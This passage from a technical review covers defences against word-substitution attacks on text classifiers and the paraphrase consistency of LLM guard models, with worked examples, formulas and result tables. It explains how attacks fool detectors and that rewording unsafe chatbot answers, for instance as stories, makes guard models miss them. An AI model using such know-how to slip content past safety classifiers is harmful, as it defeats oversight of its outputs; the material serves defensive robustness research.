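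f(x) = g(m̂(x))

where m̂(x) is its estimate of the meaning. Judging by meaning alone cannot require a detector to ignore the wording. It requires the wording to affect the verdict only through what it indicates about the meaning. Human readers are in the same position, since they also have only the words and what they know about the situation.

A change of wording can reasonably change a detector's score even when the writer means the same thing. "The plot was terrible" is clear. "The plot was something else" might be meant as the same complaint, but a reader has good reason to be less sure. If a detector's score represents the probability that a review is negative, the second sentence should get a lower score. Requiring the same score for both would be a mistake, because the rewording makes the meaning harder to recover.

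Many attacks produce odd English that can mislead people too. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people mislabelled altered reviews more often than originals. Some of the extra errors came from real changes of meaning and some probably from confusion. It would be unreasonable to expect a detector to classify every altered text correctly when careful readers cannot. A fairer requirement is that its label should stay the same when readers find a rewording clear and equivalent to the original, and change when an edit leads those readers to choose a different label.

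## Defences against word substitution

Because developers cannot ask readers whether every rewording of every training text keeps its meaning, most defences against synonym substitution rely on a table of synonyms, usually computed from word embeddings. They treat every text made by swapping words within the table as equivalent to the original. Some defences train the detector on the most damaging swaps. Others change the text before it reaches the detector, either by giving all the synonyms of a word the same code or by swapping words at random. The most ambitious defences aim for certified robustness, a proof that no swap from the table can change the verdict on a given text.

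### Training on the worst replacements

The form of adversarial training that takes the least computation runs an attack once and adds the altered texts to the training data. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, tried this with PWWS, altering as many texts as made up 10% of the training set. When they ran PWWS again on the retrained detectors, accuracy on IMDB reviews had risen from 4.4% to 5.3% for a CNN and from 40.7% to 52.2% for BERT. Most new attacks had also succeeded after retraining on BERT-Attack's texts.

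Altered texts become outdated as training changes the detector, because a new search can find other replacements that fool it. Ideally, the developer would attack each text again every time the detector trains on it, but this is very slow. A typical search tests every synonym of every replaceable word before choosing a single replacement, so a text with 50 replaceable words and eight synonyms for each requires 400 queries per replacement.

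Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) timed several attacks in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*. Against an LSTM trained on AG's News, PWWS took 28,203 seconds (almost eight hours) to attack 200 texts. The training set has 120,000 texts, so a single pass through it would take about 196 days at that speed, and training usually needs several passes.

Their Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM) estimates the effect of each synonym instead of measuring it. Let w be the embedding of a word, w′ the embedding of a synonym, and g the gradient of the detector's error with respect to w. The method gives the synonym the score

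(w′ − w) · g

The score g · (w′ − w) is roughly how much the error would grow if w′ replaced w, provided that the error changes almost linearly over that distance. Suppose w is (1, 2) and g is (0.5, −0.2). A synonym at (1.4, 2.1) differs from w by (0.4, 0.1) and scores 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18. Another at (0.8, 1.5) is further from w but scores 0, because moving in that direction leaves the error unchanged.

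One backward pass through the network, a computation also used in training, gives the gradients for all the words in a text. The method can then score all 400 candidates without submitting any of them to the network. It makes the replacement with the highest score, computes new gradients for the altered text, and repeats until the verdict changes or it reaches a limit. Against the same LSTM, it took 29 seconds for 200 texts. At that rate, a pass through the training set would take about five hours. The method gains this speed with little loss of strength. It lowered a CNN's accuracy on AG's News to 37.5%, the same as PWWS, while a much slower genetic search lowered it to 30.0%.

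During training, FGPM alters each text x into a text x′ that is damaging for the detector as it currently stands. Training then minimises

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x′, y) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

where J is the usual measure of error, y is the correct label and F gives the detector's raw scores for all the labels. The last term penalises any difference between the scores of the two texts, whether or not the verdict changes. It resembles the consistency training that the next section describes.

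The two papers share several researchers and give the same figures for an undefended CNN on AG's News, so their results can be put side by side:

| Training of the CNN | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.3% | 37.5% |
| PWWS texts added once | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| New FGPM texts throughout training | 92.3% | 77.0% |
| New FGPM texts and the penalty on differing scores | 91.8% | 88.0% |

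Most of the gain comes from making new altered texts during training. The accuracies under attack come from only 200 texts, so each could be off by a few points, but the gaps between the rows are much larger than that. Some refinements that work well for images failed here. TRADES, for example, left the CNN with 33.5% accuracy under PWWS, which is lower than with normal training.

Adversarial training can't guarantee protection, because it makes the detector resist the replacements that one search tends to find, and a different search may find others. FGPM also takes synonyms only from a fixed neighbourhood of each word, so training with it doesn't cover replacements outside that neighbourhood.

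### One code for all synonyms

A developer can convert "terrible" and "dire" to the same word before the detector sees them, instead of teaching the detector to respond to both in the same way. The synonym encoding of Wang, Jin and colleagues does this with a dictionary that assigns every word a common word as its code.

To build the dictionary, the program goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. For each word that has no code yet, it looks up the ten nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in counter-fitted embeddings. If any of these neighbours already have codes, the word gets the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the word's code to any neighbours that still lack one. For example, if "terrible" became its own code and the program also assigned that code to "dire" and "awful", the detector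 would read "the plot was terrible" for all three versions of the sentence. The developer trains the detector on encoded texts and encodes every new text in the same way.

Giving neighbouring words the same code adds almost no computation to training and works with any kind of detector. With BERT on IMDB, this defence lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.3% to 89.5% but raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy barely fell under attack because PWWS could rarely change the detector's encoded input. However, the synonym sets for all the methods came from the same embeddings, which suits a defence that merges neighbours in those embeddings. An attacker using another thesaurus would find more synonyms with different codes.

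When words share a code, the detector can no longer distinguish between them. If "good" and "superb" share one, it cannot separate mild praise from strong praise. Because a word can take its code from a neighbour that took its own from another neighbour, two words can share a code even though they are too far apart to count as synonyms. If a slur and the ordinary name of a group ended up with the same code, a toxicity detector would lose a distinction it needs.

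To test whether such losses matter, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the words in AG's News test items with arbitrary dictionary words. A normally trained CNN lost only 2.4% of its accuracy, and they concluded that classifiers tolerate this kind of interference. However, random replacements seldom hit the few words that determine the classification, and the topic of a news item is usually clear from many words at once. The test therefore gives little reason to expect that an insult detector could do without fine distinctions.

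The strength of the defence also depends on the order in which the program assigns codes. When the researchers went through the vocabulary in random order, accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, but the defence became much weaker. The same set of synonyms can end up with one code or two, depending on which word comes first.

### Random replacements and voting

A fixed code always encodes a given text the same way, so an attack text that fools the detector once will fool it every time. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, therefore replace words at random. Whenever the detector trains on a text, their program picks a substitution rate, chooses that share of the words and swaps each for a random synonym. Over many passes, the detector trains on many versions of each text, but the training set stays the same size. The program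 makes the same kind of random replacements in every new text before the detector classifies it.

On IMDB, this lowered an LSTM's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 88.8% to 87.0% but raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 26.3% to 82.2%. Adding PWWS texts to the training data once had raised it only to 29.3%.

Part of this gain may come from disrupting the attacker's search. PWWS measures how much each word matters by comparing scores, and the defence's random replacements change the score even when the attacker submits the same text twice. An attacker could remove much of this noise by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores, so the 82.2% may not hold against someone who knows about the defence.

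The detector also makes only one random draw per text, so it can give different verdicts on the same comment. If it misses an insult in 10% of draws, someone who posts the insult five times has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting it through at least once, without changing a word. A majority vote over many random versions of the text makes the verdict far more stable, and with enough votes it is possible to prove that the majority will hold. Hauser and colleagues' defence adds up the scores of eight random versions.

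### Interval bounds

The first certificates against word substitution used bounds rather than voting. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes this approach, which was introduced in 2019 by two groups, one of them Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues. The method computes the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take under any permitted synonym substitutions. If the correct label wins even with the least favourable output values, no permitted substitution can change the verdict.

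For example, the invented linear detector flags a review as negative when the sum s is above 0. In "the plot was terrible and the acting weak", the bias and all the words except "terrible" and "weak" contribute −1.4 to s. An attacker may replace "terrible" (weight 2.6) with "dire" (0.1) and "weak" (1.1) with "feeble" (0.6), so s can range from −1.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = −0.7 to −1.4 + 2.6 + 1.1 = 2.3. Because this range includes values below 0, there is no certificate, and using both "dire" and "feeble" does change the verdict. If training raised the weight of "dire" to 1.5, the lowest value would be 0.7, and the detector would flag all four versions of the review as negative.

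In a deeper network, the computed ranges are wider than the real ones. Suppose the embedding of "terrible" is (3, 1) and that of "dire" is (1, 3), and the network adds the two numbers. The sum is 4 for both words. But the method records only that each number lies between 1 and 3, so its range for the sum is 2 to 6. Each layer can widen the ranges further, until they are too wide to prove anything.

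Developers deal with this by training the network to keep its ranges narrow, which makes it less accurate. In tests by Wang, Jin and colleagues, a CNN trained this way kept 72.5% accuracy on IMDB reviews under PWWS, but it scored only 78.6% on ordinary reviews, compared with 88.7% after normal training. The same training lowered the accuracy of an LSTM that sorted Yahoo! Answers questions by topic from 71.6% to 51.2%, even without an attack. The researchers did not try the method on BERT, because it is too large for useful bounds. Ye and colleagues add that the method needs whole words as inputs, which excludes detectors that split words into pieces.

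### SAFER: from a vote to a proof

SAFER obtains its certificates from a random vote, a technique known as randomised smoothing. It treats the detector as a black box and needs only its verdicts, so it works with BERT as well as with smaller networks. Each word has a set of permitted synonyms, which the attacker may use, and a separate sampling set, from which the defence draws random replacements. An invented example with small sets shows how the proof works:

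| Word | Attacker may replace it with | Defence draws at random from |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | dire | terrible, dire, awful, dreadful, horrible |
| dire | terrible | dire, terrible, awful, dreadful, grim |
| weak | feeble | weak, feeble, thin, flimsy, poor |
| feeble | weak | feeble, weak, thin, flimsy, frail |

All other words stay as they are. For "the plot was terrible and the acting weak", the defence can draw any of five words in one place and any of five in the other, which makes 25 equally likely versions. If the underlying detector labels 22 of them negative and 3 positive, the majority verdict is negative.

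An attacker now submits "the plot was dire and the acting feeble". The defence again has 25 versions to draw from. The sampling sets of "terrible" and "dire" have four words in common, and so do those of "weak" and "feeble", so 4 × 4 = 16 of the versions are the same as before, and the underlying detector gives the same answers on them. The other nine are new.

In the worst case, all nine versions that drop out were votes for negative and all nine new ones are votes for positive. Negative then has 22 − 9 = 13 votes and positive has 3 + 9 = 12, so the verdict stays negative. Replacing only one of the two words exchanges just five versions, so it can shift fewer votes. Therefore no permitted substitution can change the verdict, and the proof did not require running the detector on any of the attacker's texts.

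If only 21 of the original versions had been negative, the worst case would be 12 votes to 13, and there would be no certificate. Even then, an attack might not exist, because the nine new versions might well be negative too, but the votes on the original text are not enough to prove it.

To state the condition for any text, let r(w) be the smallest share of a word's sampling set that it has in common with the sampling set of any permitted synonym. In the example it is 4/5 for both words. The largest share of the votes that an attacker can affect is

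Q = 1 − r(w₁) × r(w₂) × … × r(wₙ)

Here Q is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is the nine versions out of 25. The correct label can lose at most Q and a rival label can gain at most Q. If p₁ is the correct label's share of the vote and p₂ is the largest share of any other label, the verdict is certain to hold when

p₁ − p₂ > 2Q

A vote of 22 to 3 gives a margin of 0.76, just above the required 0.72, while 21 to 4 gives 0.68, which is too low. Ye and colleagues prove that no weaker condition would be safe if these votes are all one knows about the detector.

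A real review has too many versions to check them all, so the defence estimates the share that gets each label from 5,000 random versions. To keep the chance of a false certificate at or below 1%, it raises the required margin slightly, by about 0.046 when there are two labels.

Long texts can be hard to certify because each replaceable word with r below 1 increases Q. If a review had 50 such words, each with an r of 0.98, Q would be 0.64 and the required margin would be 1.27. The review could not be certified, because a margin can't exceed 1. SAFER reduces this problem by giving the same sampling set to many related words. It first finds all the words that a chain of synonyms connects to a given word. If there are fewer than 100, they all share one sampling set, so r is 1 and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. This is similar to giving the whole cluster one code, except that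 the detector sees a random member each time. In larger clusters, each word's sampling set contains only its 100 closest words, so some differences between the sets remain.

The size limit controls a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured with a CNN on IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the detector both classifies correctly and has a certificate for.

| Largest sampling set | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Certified accuracy |
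|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

If each set contains 20 words, the sets for two synonyms often differ too much to certify a verdict. Increasing the size to 1,000 lets nearly every correct verdict be certified, but the random replacements then remove so much of the review's meaning that many verdicts are wrong.

The best certified accuracy was only slightly higher than the 79.7% that Ye and colleagues obtained with interval bounds, and they used 1,250 reviews, so chance could explain the difference. The larger advantage is that SAFER works with BERT, where its certified accuracy was 87.4%. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, no attack that only uses substitutions from the table could push accuracy below that. An undefended BERT had 91% accuracy on ordinary reviews and 20.1% when TextFooler attacked it.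 But certifying one review with SAFER takes 5,000 runs of the detector.

SAFER did much worse on a collection of Amazon reviews with five possible labels. Its certified accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. More labels leave less room for a wide margin. If the labels are star ratings, the difference between four and five stars may also depend on how strong the reviewer's words are, and random synonyms blur differences in strength.

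### Closer synonyms and other edits

SAFER draws every word in a sampling set with equal probability, however far its meaning is from that of the original word. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, consider this unrealistic and draw closer synonyms more often. For example, their method replaces "good" with "excellent" more often than with "admirable", because the embedding of "excellent" is closer to that of "good".

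Their certificate also takes a different form. Give each synonym a rank by closeness, so that the nearest has rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. The certificate states a radius, and the verdict holds as long as the ranks of all the replacements in the text add up to no more than that radius. If p₁ and p₂ are again the shares of the two leading labels, the radius is the larger of

(1/2ε) ln(p₁/p₂)  and  −(1/ε) ln(1 − p₁ + p₂)

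where ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms in a word's list. With 50 synonyms, ε is 0.1, and a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of about 16. The attacker could replace 16 words with their nearest synonyms, or four words with their fourth nearest, without changing the verdict. Lists of 250 synonyms would raise the radius to about 80 for the same vote, but such heavy noise makes a vote as clear as that less likely.

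Zhang and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for their method, Text-CRS, than for SAFER in most of their tests. For BERT on IMDB, with the smallest of three synonym lists, Text-CRS reached 89.6% and SAFER 86.4%. With the largest lists, however, CISS, a method that combines random noise with interval bounds, certified 84.0% of the IMDB reviews and Text-CRS only 78.8%. This contradicts their claim that Text-CRS beats both SAFER and CISS in every setting. Their table also gives no radius for these accuracies, and a certificate for a radius of 1 guarantees much less than one for a radius of 100.

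Text-CRS can also certify a detector against inserted, deleted and reordered words, which SAFER cannot do. For BERT on IMDB with the lowest noise, it certified between 90.8% and 92.2% of the reviews against each of these changes.

### Limiting slope and curvature

*S-GBT*, from June 2026, returns to computing bounds inside the network. An earlier method by two of the same researchers, growth bound matrices (GBM), computes for every input number the steepest slope that the output can have anywhere, and trains the network to make these slopes small. S-GBT also limits the curvature, or how fast the slope itself can change. If δⱼ is the change in the j-th input number, Mⱼ the largest possible slope and Tⱼₖ the largest possible curvature, then the output F satisfies

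|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

The formula does not provide the tighter guarantee that the paper claims. Since Mⱼ limits the slope everywhere, the first sum alone already limits the change in the output, and adding the second sum can only loosen that limit. The curvature term would tighten the guarantee if the first sum used the actual slope at x instead of the largest slope anywhere. Any benefit from S-GBT must therefore come from its effect on training, which produces a smoother network.

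The headline result, a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, is the share of verdicts that survived one particular attack, not the share with a proof. The researchers drew 1,000 test texts that the detector had already classified correctly, so the figure excludes its ordinary mistakes. With S-GBT, the CNN classified only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. Multiplying the two percentages gives an accuracy of about 57% after the attack.

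The same calculation changes the ranking on IMDB. The table below covers CNNs attacked with PWWS. ATFL is the adversarial training with FGPM described above. ASCC is also a form of adversarial training, but it searches the whole region of the embedding space between a word and its synonyms.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Correct verdicts that survived | After-attack accuracy (product) |
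|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 62% |
| ATFL | 85.0% | 63.6% | 54% |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6% | 62.2% | 54% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 69% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 64% |

S-GBT kept the largest share of its correct verdicts, but GBM would classify more reviews correctly after the attack because its initial accuracy is higher. With a BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes text in both directions, S-GBT is better on both measures, with an accuracy of about 76% after the attack compared with 69% for GBM. The paper is inconsistent about which model kept 86.1% of its verdicts under PWWS, naming the BiLSTM in one place and the CNN in another.

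Synonym encoding and ATFL look weaker in this comparison than in the papers that introduced them. One likely reason is that both defences were designed around neighbours in an embedding space, while PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet and another attack uses HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning.

The comparison includes only CNNs and BiLSTMs. The paper derives its curvature limits only for convolutional and LSTM networks, and it notes that these limits have little effect in some common designs where the curvature is almost always zero. The results therefore do not show how well these defences would protect BERT, let alone a current guard model.

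### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the substitutions in the defender's synonym table. SAFER's table lists words as synonyms if their counter-fitted embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and its proof covers every combination of these substitutions, including those that no known attack would find. It does not cover words missing from the table, misspellings or rewritten sentences. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from the context, so many of them would fall outside the table. Ye and colleagues leave attacks that go outside the table to future work, and *S-GBT* notes that many certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which is often unrealistic.

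A larger table would cover more attacks, but it would also contain more words that change the meaning. The proof treats all entries alike, so if the table lists "just" as a synonym of "hardly", a certificate for "always watchable yet hardly memorable" guarantees the same verdict for "always watchable yet just memorable", even if a reader would judge the second version differently. Certified accuracy counts a text as a success only if every permitted version receives the original label, including versions for which that label is no longer correct, so a detector can score higher by ignoring a change of opinion. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in certificates for images.

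The table is likely to contain many words that are related but not interchangeable, and these are probably a greater danger than opposites. Counter-fitted embeddings keep most opposites apart, but Chiang and Lee found that they do not do the same for synonyms with the wrong sense. The table will also contain words of different strength, such as "weak" and "dreadful" in a chain of criticisms.

Certificates against other kinds of edit can be worse in this respect, because they may cover edits that reverse the meaning. For example, a guarantee that deleting any one word from "the plot was not terrible" leaves the verdict unchanged also covers deleting "not". If the detector correctly classifies the original sentence as not negative, the certificate proves that it will wrongly give "the plot was terrible" the same verdict.

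Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how often the assumption of equal meaning fails. They asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT whether texts altered by TextFooler were still similar in meaning to the originals. The answer was yes for 85% of the IMDB reviews but only 58% of the AG's News items. The researchers still counted the original label as correct when they tested their defence on texts altered by TextFooler. This is usually reasonable for news topics, since an item about football is still about football after several bad substitutions. It is less safe for toxicity detection, because a single word can turn criticism into abuse.

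A developer could ask people to check the table and remove doubtful pairs. This would make the certificates more meaningful, but a fixed table still gives a word the same synonyms in every sentence, whatever the word means there. Checking pairs in context would require judging individual texts, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

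## Guard models and paraphrase

A guard model rated the chatbot answer "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 for safety and the answer "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would accept the first refusal and flag the second. Both are harmless, although only the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe. The pair comes from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested six guard models on ordinary paraphrases not chosen to fool them.

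Guard models are language models, mostly much larger than BERT, so they may depend less on particular words. But they must handle a wider range of rewordings than the word swaps that certificates cover, because a chatbot can give the same answer in completely different words.

### Six guard models and ordinary paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, all from 2024, in two sizes each. The smaller versions have 1 or 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones have 8 or 9 billion. Each model reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's answer, with instructions to judge only the answer.

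The prompts came from ToxiGen. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered them and then rephrased each answer, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. The same model judged whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original, and the researchers discarded those it rejected. The guard models scored the rest. The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase changes a guard model's verdict.

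Using one model as both writer and judge saves resources, but the model may overlook its own mistakes. The researchers tested the model's judgement on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It classified 301 pairs as equivalent, and the human ratings supported 193 of these (64%). Counting only its most confident answers raised this share to 92% but identified just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

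The filter probably did better on the paraphrases than on the test pairs, because Qwen's paraphrases were meant to be equivalent, while only about a quarter of the test pairs were. If four in five paraphrases were faithful and the filter made errors at the same rates, about 96% of those it kept would be faithful. But a single bad paraphrase can make the whole set count as a flip. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. A higher score is reasonable, because the new sentence allows authorised people in and reads like routine security advice.

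Paraphrasing can also change the tone. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found that news articles and their machine-written paraphrases sometimes had high similarity scores but conveyed different sentiments.

Pinneri and Louizos also checked some paraphrases by hand, including a set of refusals. Llama Guard 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.976 across many prompts. For at least one prompt, however, it scored this sentence close to zero, 0.99 lower than the standard refusal. Such failures must be rare, given the high average, but a bad paraphrase cannot explain them.

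### Few unsafe answers

The researchers divided the original answers into three groups according to the guard model's score. These are the label flip rates before any extra training:

| Guard model | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
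| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

Pinneri and Louizos do not report the size of each group, but the percentages give some clues. Granite Guardian 8B's confidently safe group must contain more than 1,500 answers, because at least one answer flipped and the flip rate was only 0.06%. The unsafe groups are probably much smaller, since 35.71% fits 5 answers out of 14 and 53.12% fits 17 out of 32. These counts are guesses, as multiples such as 10 out of 28 would fit too.

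If Granite Guardian 2B's result is 5 out of 14, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%. The table therefore cannot show which model handles unsafe answers most consistently. But all six rates are high, so rewording often overturned a confident verdict of "unsafe".

Some of these reversals may have corrected mistakes. Nearly all the answers scored as safe, so a few of the low scores could be false alarms triggered by a phrase that a paraphrase would remove. In other cases, Qwen may have softened a hostile answer. The study has no human labels for these answers, so it cannot show which of two conflicting verdicts was wrong.

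The low rates for safe answers are only weak evidence that the models track meaning, because a detector that labeled everything safe would score 0% in that group.

### Training for the same score

To make the models more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them further on sets of paraphrases, again without human labels. The guard model scores every paraphrase in a set, and the program computes a shared target p̂ from the scores. Training then reduces the average distance from the target, known as an L1 loss:

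L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here n is the number of paraphrases and pᵢ is the score of the i-th one. The program adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

The loss is zero whenever all the scores in a set are equal, so a model that gave every answer a score of 0.99 would meet the training goal perfectly. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal.

Suppose a guard model gives five versions of a harmful answer safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.96 and 0.99. The mean is 0.51, just above the threshold for safe. Training the model towards the mean would teach it to classify all five versions as safe, although it had correctly flagged three of them. In this case, training towards the median, 0.30, would teach it to flag all five.

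Pinneri and Louizos designed a "skew-aware" target to avoid this upward pull. Their program first converts each score to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then uses the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of the converted scores to measure how lopsided they are:

skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the skewness is clearly positive, a few scores lie far above the rest, and the program sets a low target, such as the 25th percentile. In the example, the skewness is about 0.76 and the target is 0.20. If a few scores lie far below the rest, the program sets a high target, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it sets the target slightly below the middle, such as at the 40th percentile.

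The results confirm that averaging can produce this empty consistency. With the mean as the target, the smaller models' flip rate on ambiguous answers was 3.2%, compared with 31.7% for the skew-aware target. But some models trained on the mean no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. The median also lowered accuracy, while the skew-aware target raised it for five of the six models.

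The skew-aware target also has a weakness. If a guard model scores a harmful answer 0.20 in one wording and between 0.85 and 0.95 in four others, the rule sets the target at about 0.92. Training toward that target removes the only correct detection, the 0.20 score. Because the method uses no labels, it can move a model's scores toward its majority verdict but cannot check whether that verdict is right.

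### Flip rates, accuracy and calibration

The table shows each model before and after training with the skew-aware target. Accuracy and calibration are measured on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers that people labelled safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
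| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

The average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. ShieldGemma 2B improved most by this measure, but it still judged fewer than half of the BeaverTails answers correctly, so its consistency is of little use.

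The average flip rate is also a misleading summary. It is the plain mean of the three groups' rates, so a handful of unsafe answers counts as much as well over a thousand safe ones. Llama Guard 8B's 44.5% does not mean that rewording changed the verdict on 44.5% of answers. (Two of the later averages also disagree with the paper's own group rates, which would give 27.8% for Llama Guard 8B and 5.3% for Granite Guardian 8B.)

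Another experiment in the same paper changed this average without changing any verdict. It used temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back to a score. With T at 5, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31 and a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. Every score stays on its own side of 0.5, but ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate fell from 29.8% to 1.1%, because many stable answers moved from the safe group into the ambiguous one and lowered the flip rate there.

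Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates for just two groups of answers, those scored below 0.5 and those scored 0.5 or higher. After training, the rate fell for unsafe answers in all six models but rose for safe answers in five. With Llama Guard 1B, for instance, it fell from 79.5% to 36.8% among unsafe answers and rose from 1.3% to 2.9% among safe ones.

Because the safe group is so much larger, training may have increased the total number of flips. Llama Guard 1B's flip rates for unsafe answers are consistent with 31 out of 39 before training and 32 out of 87 afterwards. If there were 2,000 answers, the total number of flips would have risen from about 56 to nearly 90. These counts are inferred, but such an increase would mean that training made verdicts less stable overall.

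Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points (the researchers quote the relative increase, 2.5%). They argue that the gains show a change in what the models have learned, since temperature scaling cannot change any verdict. But lowering every score slightly can also raise the accuracy of a model that misses many unsafe answers, and the skew-aware target is biased towards lower scores. A comparison with the original models at a better threshold would help separate the two explanations.

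A guard model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ of the n answers fall into bin m. Training lowered this error by 28% and 35% for the two Llama Guard models and by less for ShieldGemma. For Granite Guardian, which had started with the smallest errors, it rose by about half in the larger model and nearly doubled in the smaller one. The results do not support a general rule that more consistent models are better calibrated.

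### Pirates and lawyers

A model might learn to ignore only the kinds of rewording it was trained on. To test this, Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in four new styles: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Flip rate, confidently unsafe | Flip rate, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
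| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

On balance, the training transferred only in part to new styles, though the researchers conclude that the gains carry over. They did for confidently unsafe answers, but the flip rate for confidently safe answers rose in three of the six models. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate on ambiguous answers also rose slightly, from 68.9% to 72.0%.

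Before training, the new styles changed the verdict on 6% to 49% of the confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Some rewrites changed the meaning. One turned a recommendation to seclude mentally disabled people into a question about whether to do so.

Another paraphrase turned a statement that the Mexican flag should not fly in the United States into a pirate's speech. Llama Guard 8B scored the plain version 0.21 and the pirate version 0.85 before training, and 0.56 and 0.44 afterwards. Training made the gap much smaller, but the two versions still fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

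### Restyled answers with human labels

In a smaller study, *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) collected the human labels that Pinneri and Louizos lacked. They had a language model rewrite 50 unsafe and 50 safe chatbot answers as bullet points, news reports or stories. People then labelled the rewritten answers, and the new labels agreed with the original ones in at least 99% of cases.

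Rewriting the answers as stories did not affect people's judgement of them, but it made three of the four guard models miss more unsafe ones. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 unsafe answers instead of 6, ShieldGemma 9B missed 35 instead of 25, and WildGuard missed 6 instead of 1. Llama Guard 8B missed 1 instead of 2, but flagged 9 safe answers instead of 6. Using bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. With 50 answers in each group, the smaller differences could be chance, but HarmBench's 12 additional misses are hard to attribute to chance.

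Guard models can also make consistent mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected 5–92% of the paraphrases. Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt, which brought the false alarm rate to 11–23%. But on a benchmark of harmful prompts, the share they caught fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

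### The word "you"

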